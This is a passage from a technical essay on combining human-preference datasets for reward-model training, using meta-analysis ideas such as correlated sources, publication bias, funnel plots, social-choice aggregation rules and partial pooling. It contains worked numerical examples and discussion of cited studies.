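With a correlation of 0.5, five datasets count as 1.7. Even an unlimited number would count as only 2.

Overlap is common because new labels are cheaper to collect than new conversations. HelpSteer2-Preference adds preference labels to responses from HelpSteer2. Lambert notes that UltraFeedback also has derivatives, which pair a highly rated response with a lower-rated one. A team that pools UltraFeedback with one of its derivatives is probably using many of the same GPT-4 ratings twice.

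The simplest remedy is to remove exact copies and keep one version of each dataset. When datasets overlap only in part, for example because they share a judge, a multilevel model can account for it:

estimate for dataset j in group i = overall mean + group effect vᵢ + dataset effect uᵢⱼ + sampling error eᵢⱼ

All the datasets in a group share its effect. Suppose one AI judge labelled four large datasets, with estimates of 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42, and two separate groups of people labelled two others, with estimates of 0.10 and 0.00. Sampling error is negligible. An ordinary random-effects analysis gives each dataset a sixth of the weight, while a multilevel model gives each of the three groups about a third:

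| Method | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random-effects, six datasets | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| Multilevel model, three groups | 0.17 | −0.35 to 0.68 |
| Robust variance estimation, equal weights | 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.79 |

In the ordinary analysis, the effect appears clearly positive. The multilevel model counts the judge as one opinion out of three, and the three differ too much to establish whether the effect is positive or negative.

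Robust variance estimation, the method in the last row, keeps the original weights and corrects only the standard error. It works like the clustered standard errors described earlier, with groups of datasets in place of individual raters:

SE² = sum over groups of (sum within the group of weight × (estimate − mean))² / (sum of weights)²

Four estimates that are too high for the same reason therefore count as one large error instead of four small ones. The method doesn't require the analyst to know how strongly the errors are correlated, which is useful because overlapping datasets rarely come with that information.

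Both methods need more groups than most teams have. With only three groups, a multilevel model can't estimate the between-group variance well. The basic robust formula underestimates the error when groups are few, so the interval in the table already includes a correction factor of 3/(3 − 1) on SE² and a multiplier of 4.30 from the t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. Statisticians commonly distrust robust results with fewer than 4 degrees of freedom, and three groups provide at most 2.

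Deciding what counts as a group is also hard. If A and B share a judge, B and C share prompts, and C and D share raters, all four belong to one group, and the team may have no independent groups left to compare. The methods can't correct a bias that every group has. If the judge and both groups of people overrate long answers, all three averages in the table are too high.

### How far more sources can help

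The regret bounds of Shi and colleagues, from the previous section, separate the errors that additional sources can reduce from those they can't. In their setting, an AI system learns over K rounds. In each round it produces a response, and M sources compare that response with one from a fixed reference system. Regret is the gap between the best achievable chance of beating the reference, as judged by an ideal rater, and the system's own chance, summed over all rounds.

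Their bound on regret, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

√(K/M) + ω

The first term is the effect of random noise in the labels. It shrinks as M grows, because averaging M independent labels divides their variance by M. The second term, ω, limits how far each source can depart from the ideal rater in total, over all rounds. If a source is wrong by 5 percentage points in every round, ω is 500 over 10,000 rounds.

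Shi and colleagues use a simple example to show why no algorithm can avoid the second term in the worst case. The ideal rater would prefer one of two responses to the reference 55% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but every source picks at random. Each source is therefore off by at most 5 percentage points, so ω is at most 500 over 10,000 rounds. The labels contain no information about which response is better, so on average the system picks the worse one half the time. Its expected regret is 5,000 × 0.05 = 250, and adding sources would not reduce it because their labels would also be random.

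The two terms are equal when M = K/ω². With 10,000 rounds and an ω of 20, that is 25 sources, and adding more helps little. But an ω of 20 means an average error of only 0.2 percentage points. If the error is a constant 5 points, ω is already five times the noise term for a single source. Because ω then grows in proportion to K, the guarantee no longer implies that the average loss per round will shrink. A persistent preference for long answers is probably closer to this case.

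Shi and colleagues show how much worse regret can be when a system treats the labels as unbiased. The system they analyse averages all the labels, calculates a confidence interval that allows only for chance, and chooses the response that looks best at the favourable end of that interval. In their counterexample, every source has the same error, so more labels narrow the interval without moving it towards the truth, as happened with the interval from 0.23 to 0.27. The system can then keep choosing a bad response, and its regret can grow as ω√K. With ω = 20 and K = 10,000 rounds, that is about 2,000, compared with 40 from the other formula with 25 sources.

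The result concerns systems that choose what to try next, so their mistakes can compound. A simple average of five fixed datasets doesn't amplify a bias of 0.15. The result also doesn't apply to every unweighted method, because the proof relies on how one family of algorithms is known to behave on a related problem.

Shi and colleagues limit the damage by giving less weight to comparisons on which the plausible reward models disagree most, since a biased label can do the most harm there. Their algorithm works without identifying which source is wrong, but it needs an upper limit for ω, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true value is above that limit.

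They also assume that the sources' labels are independent for any given pair of responses. Sources that share a judge or a labeling habit may break this assumption. By the formula for the effective number of sources, 16 sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduce noise only as much as 4 independent ones.

### Antidepressant trials that journals did not publish

Missing studies can bias an average in the same way, even if every available study is sound. The best-known example concerns antidepressants. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must give their trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so its files include trials that never appeared in a journal.

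In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, with the published articles. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in articles that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all 74 trials positive.

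The pooled effects show how much this mattered. They give the advantage of the drugs over placebo in standard deviations:

| Trials | Source of the results | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | FDA files | 0.31 |
| Unpublished | FDA files | 0.15 |
| Published | FDA files | 0.37 |
| Published | Journal articles | 0.41 |

The drugs still did better than placebo, but the articles made them look about a third more effective than they were. The missing trials account for 0.06 of the difference of 0.10. The other 0.04 arose because the articles reported more favourable results than the FDA had for the same trials.

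A weighted average describes the effect of the missing trials:

true average = share published × published average + share unpublished × unpublished average

About 73% of the patients were in published trials, and 0.73 × 0.37 + 0.27 × 0.15 = 0.31, the FDA's figure. This calculation would have been impossible without the files, because nobody would have known the unpublished trials' results or their share of the patients.

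### Funnel plots with few datasets

When no regulator holds the missing results, analysts look for indirect signs of them. One sign is asymmetry in a funnel plot of effect against study size, such as the gap in the plot for the magnesium trials. Egger's test checks for asymmetry by testing whether effects change with the standard error.

Cochrane usually advises against testing for funnel-plot asymmetry with fewer than ten studies. The five datasets on informal tone from the earlier sections show why. The largest, A, has an effect of +0.30, and the smallest, D, has −0.40, so the plot looks lopsided. Egger's regression estimates that the effect falls by 0.56 between a dataset of A's precision and one of D's. But the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.0 to a rise of 0.9 (p = 0.32), so the team can't tell whether any datasets are missing.

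Even with more datasets, a funnel plot could mislead. If small datasets come from specialists and large ones from website visitors, a lopsided plot could reflect a real difference between raters rather than missing datasets. A plot can also be symmetrical when datasets are missing. Small drug trials often go unpublished because their results aren't statistically significant, but a preference dataset with 50,000 comparisons will show a significant effect for almost any feature. If companies instead withhold datasets that failed to improve their models, large and small ones may disappear equally often, leaving the funnel symmetrical around the wrong average.

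### Comparisons that never reach the public

Much preference data stays private. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Labelling companies' default contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. The datasets behind the most popular models come from professional workforces, so an analysis of public data may reveal little about the raters who shaped those models.

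By the formula for unpublished trials, if public datasets hold a tenth of all comparisons and have an average effect of +0.30, while private ones average zero, the overall average is only +0.03. There is no equivalent of the FDA's files from which to get the private datasets' figures. A team that wants to know only what its own users prefer needs those figures less, provided that some public dataset represents those users.

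Buyers also discard data they have paid for. In a typical six-week contract, according to Lambert, they throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. This is reasonable if the raters were still learning the instructions. But if a buyer judges quality by agreement with its own staff, the published dataset will show more agreement than the full data did.

Filtering individual pairs can greatly change an effect. Suppose raters choose the polite response 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. One publisher releases every comparison. Another has three raters judge each pair and releases only the pairs on which all three agree. If the raters judge independently, all three choose the polite response in 21.6% of pairs and the other response in 6.4%. The polite response wins 77% of the released pairs, and its log-odds is 1.22, exactly three times as large. An analyst would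 find a large disagreement between the two datasets even though their raters have identical tastes. If every publisher used this filter, the analyst would find no disagreement, but all the effects would be three times too large.

Dropping ties has a milder effect of the same kind, as the earlier example of politeness showed, and the published file often omits the number of ties. Researchers also add their own filters. Movva and colleagues used an already filtered version of Community Alignment, and they also kept at most 1,000 pairs from each Reddit forum so that a few forums wouldn't dominate.

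Publishers could make these gaps visible with little effort. Medical journals expect trial reports to include the number of patients who entered the trial, dropped out, and remained in the analysis. A dataset's publisher could likewise report how many comparisons it collected, how many were ties, and how many it removed for each reason. Releasing the removed comparisons in a separate file would be better still, because analysts could then check whether the filters changed the result.

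## Whether one average can represent conflicting preferences

The most serious objection to treating preference datasets like clinical trials is that raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken. The magnesium trials addressed a question with one right answer, which was whether magnesium lowers the death rate after a heart attack. But if raters in one dataset want an informal tone and raters in another don't, more data won't resolve the disagreement, and an average of their preferences may suit nobody.

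The objection to averaging concerns labels that reflect taste or values. When raters instead judge which of two summaries is accurate, there is a right answer, and disagreement between datasets is a sign of error, much as in medicine.

One reply is that a group can have an average even when its members differ. A drug affects patients differently, but its average effect in a stated population is a fact about that population even if no patient experiences it. Likewise, a definite share of a company's users would choose one response over another, and a survey can estimate that share.

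The reply works for shares of choices but less well for strength of preference. An analyst can subtract deaths in one hospital from deaths in another because they share a unit, but strengths of preference have no obvious common unit, and different ways of averaging them can give opposite answers.

### What a Bradley-Terry model learns from two groups

Suppose 60% of raters favour response A by a score difference of 2, and 40% favour response B by 6. The first group picks A 88% of the time and the second 0.25% of the time. There are several ways to combine them:

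| Method | Score lead of A | Equivalent win rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two leads, weighted by group size | −1.20 | 23% |
| Average the two win rates, weighted by group size | +0.12 | 53% |
| Concatenate the data, with equal numbers of labels from each group | −0.23 | 44% |
| Average the two leads, weighted by precision | +1.88 | 87% |

A Bradley-Terry model trained on the pooled comparisons learns the lead of +0.12 if 60% of the labels come from the first group, because it must match the overall win rate of 53%. If the groups supply equal numbers of labels, the model scores B higher instead.

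The pooled win rate barely reflects how strongly the second group prefers B. A rater who favours B by 6 already picks it almost every time, so a stronger preference can hardly change the labels. If the second group favoured B by 60, the model's lead for A would fall only from 0.12 to 0.11, while the average lead would fall from −1.2 to −22.8.

Precision weighting goes furthest in the other direction. The precision of a log-odds estimated from n comparisons is n × p × (1 − p), where p is the win rate. Precision is low when choices are nearly unanimous, because a log-odds of 6 is hard to distinguish from a log-odds of 7. The second group therefore gets 1.5% of the weight despite supplying 40% of the comparisons. This weighting is reasonable for estimating a single effect shared by both groups, but it is a strange way to decide how much each group's wishes matter.

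In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) found a similar pattern in reward models whose scores are weighted sums of features. When the feature differences follow a normal distribution, standard training recovers the direction of a weighted average of the raters' preferences. Each rater's weight is the average of p × (1 − p) over the comparisons, so raters who are sure of their choices get the least weight.

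Treating −1.2 as the true average and the others as distortions means assuming that a lead of 6 reflects caring three times as much as a lead of 2. But hurried raters look like raters with weak preferences, as the earlier discussion of noise explained. If the first group's choices were three times as noisy as the second's, its real lead for A would be 6, and the average would be +1.2. We can't tell from the labels alone which group cares more.

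### Borda count

With more than two responses, the ranking also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each response by how often a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on raters with different preferences ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, given unlimited data and a separate score for every response.

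*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the response with the higher observed win rate must have the higher score. Training adjusts each response's score until its average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, and a higher score raises the predicted win rate against every opponent.

This ranking favours compromises. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who score summaries by length:

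| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average score, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks it first. Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The third of the four options won the Borda count, although each political group ranked it second or third. The average of the estimated scores favoured "not at all likely".

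A compromise isn't necessarily a bad result. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count rewards broadly acceptable responses and penalises polarising ones, which critics say leads to bland responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot that learns to say little about a grant for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and would rather read something else. But they warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

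The dependence on the sampled responses is harder to defend. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about responses 1 and 2, while response 3 is rarely sampled. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the trained model ranks response 2 above response 1. At 4% the order reverses, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does, so it gains whenever response 3 appears more often. Near-copies of a response, which language models often produce, can shift the ranking in the same way.

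*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a method can fall short of the best achievable average utility in the worst case. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and a parameter β sets how reliably users choose the response with the higher utility. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 in some population. At β = 5, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99% of the time. Even then, the best achievable average could be about 2.5 times what the method achieves. For large β, standard training can have at least twice the minimum distortion, and far more when developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, as they usually do. Typical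 losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

### What it takes to identify the average

Raters who all favoured A by 0.12 would also produce a pooled win rate of 53%, but A's average lead in the divided population is −1.2. Anonymous labels can't distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues each proved that such comparisons can't in general identify even the order of the average scores.

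Meta-analysis has an advantage here over training on one merged file because it can use each dataset's name as a rough group label. If each dataset samples one group, a team can estimate the two leads separately and average them for its chosen population. Mixing raters within a dataset causes the same problem on a smaller scale. When raters differ as much as Community Alignment's did over prose and lists, pooling them shrinks the average effect by less than 5%.

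Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model should target the average score across types of user. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would not change any of that group's choices. They proved that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum of the groups' scores, plus a constant, is the only way to combine the scores that always keeps the ranking of responses the same after such a change. They regard weighting every person equally as the natural choice.

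They also show what information helps. If the same user labels two comparisons, a developer can estimate how much preferences vary and correct the predicted win rate:

win rate ≈ σ(average lead) + ½ × σ″(average lead) × variance of the leads

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a lead into a probability, and σ″ is its second derivative. The correction suits moderate disagreement, but in the example with A and B, where the variance is 15.4, it predicts a win rate of 97% instead of 53%.

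If every type of user labels every comparison, a developer can learn the best single policy exactly. But Shirali and colleagues proved that methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model, can then learn this policy only from the comparisons on which all types agree. Fitting a reward model for each type makes use of the remaining comparisons too, but requires more training.

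The sign estimator works without information about raters. Unlike standard training, it ignores the size of the score difference and only counts how often the reward model ranks the chosen response first. It relies on the assumption that individual preferences vary symmetrically around the average. Under this assumption, two responses that are equally preferred on average each win exactly 50% of comparisons, and any average lead raises the preferred response's win rate above 50%, so the majority's choice always agrees with the average.

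Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, using GPT-4o-mini to generate their choices between real chatbot responses. The learned preferences pointed 63 degrees away from the true average with standard training and 41 degrees away with the sign estimator. Disagreement with the average person's choices fell from about 12% to 8%, even though the simulated preferences weren't exactly symmetric. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports better predictions on real human feedback. But the method fails when preferences are strongly asymmetric. In the example with A and B, 60% of raters are 3.2 above the average lead and 40% are 4.8 below it, so the sign estimator follows the 53% majority and picks A.

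Another solution is to ask raters to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that pairwise comparisons can't distinguish raters divided into exact opposites from indifferent ones, because every pair splits 50–50 in both cases. A choice among three responses can reveal the groups. Suppose one group scores three responses 2, 0 and −2, and the other scores them −2, 0 and 2. Raters in these groups would pick the response scored 0 only 12% of the time, while indifferent raters would pick it 33% of the time.

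Such choices identify the whole distribution of preferences, even with one choice per rater, if the scores are weighted sums of known features, the features vary enough, and the responses raters see don't depend on their preferences. The last condition is doubtful when raters write their own prompts. Many varied comparisons per rater would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

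In practice, collecting choices among three responses instead of pairs has so far brought a modest gain. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and trained a separate model for each group that their algorithm found. For the two opposites, accuracy was 58% for both with choices among three, compared with 52% and 55% with pairs. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76% and 77%. Still, PRISM already records how a participant rated four responses to one prompt, and an analyst who keeps only one pair discards the rest.

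### Why standard training often works anyway

Standard training violates many conditions that voting theorists consider basic, yet developers use it successfully. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Most pairs get only one label, so each recorded win rate is either 0% or 100%. The researchers proved that if one response beats every other in such data, a Bradley-Terry model gives it the highest score. If several raters label each pair, training on the majority's choice has the same effect.

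This guarantee covers only the recorded labels. In the divided population, a single label favours A 53% of the time and B 47%, so the model's preference depends on which rater saw the pair. Majority voting makes the labels more stable by removing the minority's preferences. With enough raters, A's recorded win rate rises from 53% to 100%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that standard training does not meet a further condition they propose, fairness across subgroups.

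A simpler and probably more important reason for its success is that all the averages nearly agree when preferences are mild. In the example of five datasets and an informal tone, averaging the log-odds with equal weights gives −0.040, and averaging the win rates gives −0.039. The methods diverge only when some group is close to unanimous, as LMArena's visitors were when one model refused a harmful request. Near-unanimity is more likely for individual responses than for broad features.

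### Other rules and their value judgements

If an average is unsuitable, a developer has other options. Applied to responses A and B, with the scores taken at face value, they give different results:

| Rule | Result | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | B | Strong preferences count for more, and one group's gain can make up for another's loss |
| Most choices won | A | Every choice counts equally, however strong the preference |
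| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | A 25% of the time, B 75% | The largest loss matters most, however small the group |
| Proportional | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Each group is entitled to a share of the answers equal to its size |
| Separate models, or asking the user | A for the first group, B for the second | People should decide about the answers they receive |

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes protecting the worst-off group by maximising the lowest score that any group gives the model. This rule has the problem that Shirali and colleagues identified. Suppose the first group scores A and B at 2 and 0, and the second scores them at 0 and 6. The lowest score for each response is 0, so they tie. Adding 10 to the first group's scores makes B the winner, and adding 10 to the second group's scores makes A the winner, even though neither change affects either group's choices.

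Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by measuring each group's regret, the gap between its score for the shared model and its score for a model trained only for that group. A constant added to all of a group's scores cancels out of this gap. Always choosing A gives the second group a regret of 6, and always choosing B gives the first group a regret of 2. Choosing A a quarter of the time gives each group a regret of 1.5. In a test with users simulated from polls in four countries, this approach reduced the worst-off group's regret from 3.18 under standard training to 1.73. But comparing regret across groups still requires their scores to have a common unit, and a very small group can control the outcome.

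Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, favour proportionality, giving each response a probability related to the share of people who like it best. They point out that if 50.1% of people prefer A, a fully optimised model gives A every time, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses this. Comparisons don't reveal the shares exactly, so their method estimates which are possible. A proportional model represents the population well over many conversations, but a user who strongly prefers B still gets A in most of them.

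Nash learning trains a model that no other model would beat in more than half of comparisons. It reaches the limit of about β/2 that Gölz and colleagues found. With two responses it follows the majority, but it is useful when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Bradley-Terry scores can't represent such a cycle, whereas Nash learning can mix the three responses. Cycles and other conflicts also affect rankings of language models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that LMArena's single score per model may not represent what users want when their preferences differ.

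In the example, separate models give both groups what they want, and asking users what they prefer does the same without guessing each user's group. Few methods would work better for tone or length. This approach is less suitable when an answer affects other people, as with requests for help with violence, or when users prefer a falsehood. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Even a company that lets users choose needs a default for those who don't, which raises the same question about averages.

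### When to report a distribution

A team can use one test to decide whether to report a mean or a distribution. Before looking at the results, it sets the smallest effect that matters, such as 0.1 on the log-odds scale (about 2.5 percentage points of win rate), and the largest group it is willing to overrule, such as 5% of users. If groups above that size have effects clearly beyond 0.1 in opposite directions, the team reports the distribution. If all the effects have the same sign, so does every weighted average of them, and a mean with tau is usually enough.

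For informal tone, the 95% intervals of datasets A and E are entirely above +0.1, and those of C and D are entirely below −0.1. B's interval includes −0.1. If each side represents at least 5% of the users, the team should report the separate effects and the share of users each one represents. A prediction interval would show the spread, but not which groups are on which side. Structured formatting passes the test on the earlier figures, since both LMArena and Community Alignment favoured it.

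The test can also give different results for individuals and datasets. Community Alignment's raters preferred lists on average, but their preferences varied widely. If these are normally distributed with the mean and spread given earlier, about 13% of raters prefer prose by more than 0.1. A team that counts individual raters should therefore report this minority, even though the dataset clearly favours lists overall.

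A team without group labels can look for hidden disagreement by training a reward model that gives each response a mean score and a spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to calculate the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. In HH-RLHF, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but it fell to 0.53 when they combined the two. Careless raters would also lower this figure, so a low value doesn't prove that groups want different things, but it is a good reason to collect the rater identities and repeated labels needed to test whether they do.

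## Training a reward model with shared and dataset-specific parts

A team whose datasets disagree can train one reward model on all of them or a separate model on each. A single model loses what is particular to each group of raters. Separate models waste data, because raters in different datasets agree about a lot, and a model trained on one small dataset has to learn these shared preferences from a few comparisons. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each dataset gets its own estimate, but the analyst moves it towards the overall average, moving less certain estimates further.

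### How far each estimate moves

Under the random-effects model, a dataset's estimate keeps this fraction of its distance from the average:

fraction kept = tau² / (tau² + standard error²)

The formula combines two sources of information about the dataset's true effect. The dataset's own comparisons give an estimate whose variance is the standard error squared. The other datasets suggest a value near the average, with variance tau². Weighting each source by one over its variance gives the fraction.

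In the informal-tone example with five datasets, tau² is 0.074 and the average is −0.04. Dataset D's estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so it keeps 0.074/(0.074 + 0.0036), or 95%, of its distance from the average and moves only from −0.40 to −0.38. Suppose the team then buys a sixth dataset with just 33 pairs that differ in informality. Its estimate is also −0.40, but its standard error is 0.35, so it keeps 38% of its distance and moves to about −0.17.

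If the average and tau were known exactly, the typical error for such a small dataset would be 0.35 with its own estimate, 0.27 with the average and 0.22 with the partially pooled estimate. But five datasets are too few to estimate tau precisely. Across the interval for tau calculated earlier, 0.17 to 0.83, the partially pooled estimate keeps 19% to 85% of the new dataset's original distance from the average and falls between −0.11 and −0.35.

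The team also has to decide which average to use. If the new raters are hired annotators, and the difference that the earlier meta-regression found between hired annotators and website visitors is real, the relevant average is −0.22, the remaining tau is 0.12, and the estimate becomes −0.24.

Unlike the robust models described earlier, partial pooling doesn't penalise a dataset for being unusual. It moves each estimate a fraction of the way toward the average, and that fraction depends on the estimate's precision, not its distance from the average, so a minority with enough labels keeps its own result. For the same reason, partial pooling barely changes the estimates for public datasets with thousands of comparisons. It is most useful for new datasets, rare features and individual raters. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that some statisticians recommend partial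 pooling as the default in Bayesian analysis, though it usually takes a lot of computation. Pooling only five numbers takes very little.

*PEBS* applies the formula to individual raters in PRISM, who scored responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters, it fits a line that converts a reward model's score into that rater's own scale, then partially pools the slopes and the baselines. The typical error in predicting new ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Much of the improvement remained when the researcher shuffled the reward model's scores, so that part must have come from learning that some people rate everything higher than others do. Knowing this doesn't help predict which of two responses a rater will prefer, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%.

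### Two-stage and one-stage analysis

The analyses so far have had two stages: estimate the effect in each dataset, then pool the estimates. A one-stage analysis fits all the comparisons in a single hierarchical model:

log-odds(A preferred) = αᵢ + (θ + uᵢ) × feature + γᵢ × (words in A − words in B)

Here θ is the average effect and uᵢ is dataset i's departure from it. The software estimates θ, tau and the departures together, partially pooling the departures.

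Medical statisticians have argued for years about whether one-stage or two-stage meta-analysis is better. According to *Meta‐analysis using individual participant data* (Burke, Ensor and Riley, 2016), the two usually agree, and when their results differ, the cause is usually different assumptions rather than the number of stages. *Two-stage or not two-stage?* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 25 trials of vitamin D against respiratory infections, where the one-stage odds ratio was 0.88 and the two-stage odds ratio was 0.80. The researchers had estimated tau by maximum likelihood in one analysis and by DerSimonian and Laird's method in the other. With tau set to zero, the two-stage analysis also gave 0.88.

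The choice between one-stage and two-stage analysis matters more when data are sparse. Riley and colleagues recommend a one-stage analysis if most studies have fewer than about 20 to 30 participants per group, or fewer than about ten events. In seven trials with few events, the two-stage analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.31 and a tau² of zero, while the one-stage analysis gave 1.91 and 0.57.

Individual raters often have as little data as these trials. If a rater chose the polite response in all eight of her pairs, her log-odds is infinite, so a two-stage analyst has to drop her or add a small correction to both counts. Adding 0.5 gives a log-odds of 2.8 and adding 0.1 gives 4.4, so the estimate depends largely on the correction. A one-stage model uses the eight choices directly and needs no correction.

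A one-stage model makes it easier to assume too much by accident. Burke and colleagues describe two trials of nicotine gum in which the odds ratio for quitting smoking was 1.80 when the model had a separate intercept for each trial, but 1.40 when it had a single one. Sharing an intercept matters less in preference data, because randomly swapping the responses keeps it close to zero. Sharing the coefficient for length is riskier. If A's raters like long answers and D's don't, a model with one length coefficient will attribute part of that difference to any feature correlated with length.

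The two-stage approach is practical for private data because the owner of a dataset can send an estimate and its standard error without releasing any text or labels. But it doesn't work well for the internal weights of a neural network, because an individual weight doesn't keep the same meaning from one training run to another.

### Raters who prefer prose

The closest precedent is the two-stage analysis of Community Alignment's raters by Movva and colleagues, described earlier, in which prose over lists had a mean effect of −0.37 and a tau of 0.42. If raters' preferences follow a normal distribution, zero is 0.37/0.42 = 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, so 19% of raters have effects above zero, which is close to the researchers' own figure.

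The same calculation works for other features:

| Feature of the response | Mean effect | Tau | Implied share with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of wider critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
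| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Outdoor, nature-based activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The last row shows that the share alone can mislead. Many raters have effects with the opposite sign from the average, but 95% of all raters have effects between −0.16 and +0.12, so their disagreement hardly matters.

Tau also shows which features are worth personalising. After 16 comparisons, a rater's own coefficient has a standard error of about 0.5, so partial pooling keeps 41% of the difference between that coefficient and the mean for prose, and 2% for nature-based activities. After 200 comparisons, it keeps 90% and 20%.

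To test personalisation, Movva and colleagues first fitted a general model to the raters who had labelled the least. For each remaining rater, they then learned a departure δ from the general model's coefficient on a chosen feature, with a penalty of δ²/(2 × tau²) to discourage large departures. This penalty is another form of partial pooling. They learned δ from 1 to 16 of the rater's conversations and tested it on the rest.

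Personalising only the preference for prose or lists raised the AUC by up to 1.1%, at 16 conversations. With fewer conversations, it helped to choose ones in which the responses differed most in format. The gain is small for the most divisive feature in the dataset, probably because format is only one of many things that affect a choice. The researchers also personalised narrowly because adapting to a user's taste in bullet points does little harm, while adapting to their politics could create an echo chamber.

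### A shared score and a score for each dataset

A neural reward model can have the same structure. Its score for dataset i has two parts:

score in dataset i = shared score + departure i

The training loss adds a penalty to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = average of −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response) + λ × average squared size of the departures

The constant λ corresponds to 1/tau². When λ is very large, the departures vanish and one model serves every dataset, whereas setting it to zero in effect gives each dataset its own model. Developers can choose λ by checking accuracy on held-out comparisons. Many reward models turn the prompt and response into an embedding and multiply it by a list of weights called the reward head. In these models, the shared part is one list of weights, and each departure is a second list added to it.

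Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind for individual users instead of datasets in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They first tested it on 60 simulated users with known and often opposite tastes. On average, a user's own fitted preferences predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's preferences did.

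On real data, the individual parts did not help. For 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared part was 3 points more accurate than the initial reward model, and removing the individual parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new users with only five comparisons, adding an individual part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The individual parts did not help on PRISM either. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, the model found it easily, so it would have found strong individual preferences of that kind.

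This result seems to conflict with the gain from personalising format in the same dataset, plausibly because Eldagla and colleagues applied one penalty to departures in every direction of a 4,096-number embedding, whereas Movva and colleagues picked the one feature with the largest tau. A penalty weak enough to preserve a real difference in format also preserves noise in the other directions. Whole datasets have far more comparisons than individual users, so their departures should be easier to estimate, but neither study tested this.

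### Which part to deploy

The right score depends on who will use the model. If the users resemble one dataset's raters, the developer should add that dataset's departure to the shared score. If they are a known mixture of such groups, the developer should weight each departure by that group's share of users and add the results to the shared score. The shared score alone is the natural choice only when the users are unlike the raters of any dataset, or about equally like all of them. In the five-dataset example, the shared effect of informality is −0.04, but the right figure is −0.17 for the company in the earlier example, where 40% of users resemble D's raters.

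The penalty doesn't distinguish labelling errors from real preferences, so the developer also has to decide which of these each departure represents. Dropping a departure removes an error if GPT-4 labelled the dataset and chose longer answers than people would, but it removes customers' preferences if the dataset is a careful survey of them.

A more basic problem is that the data may not determine which part is which. Suppose dataset A contains only casual chat, dataset D contains only medical questions, and the datasets share no prompts. There are two ways to explain why informality has an effect of +0.30 in A and −0.40 in D:

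- The raters differ. The shared effect is −0.05, and the departures are +0.35 and −0.35.
- The prompts differ. The shared score rewards informality in casual chat and punishes it in medical answers, and both departures are zero.

Both explanations fit every label equally well, but if one of D's raters asks a casual question in deployment, the first predicts an effect of −0.40 and the second predicts +0.30.

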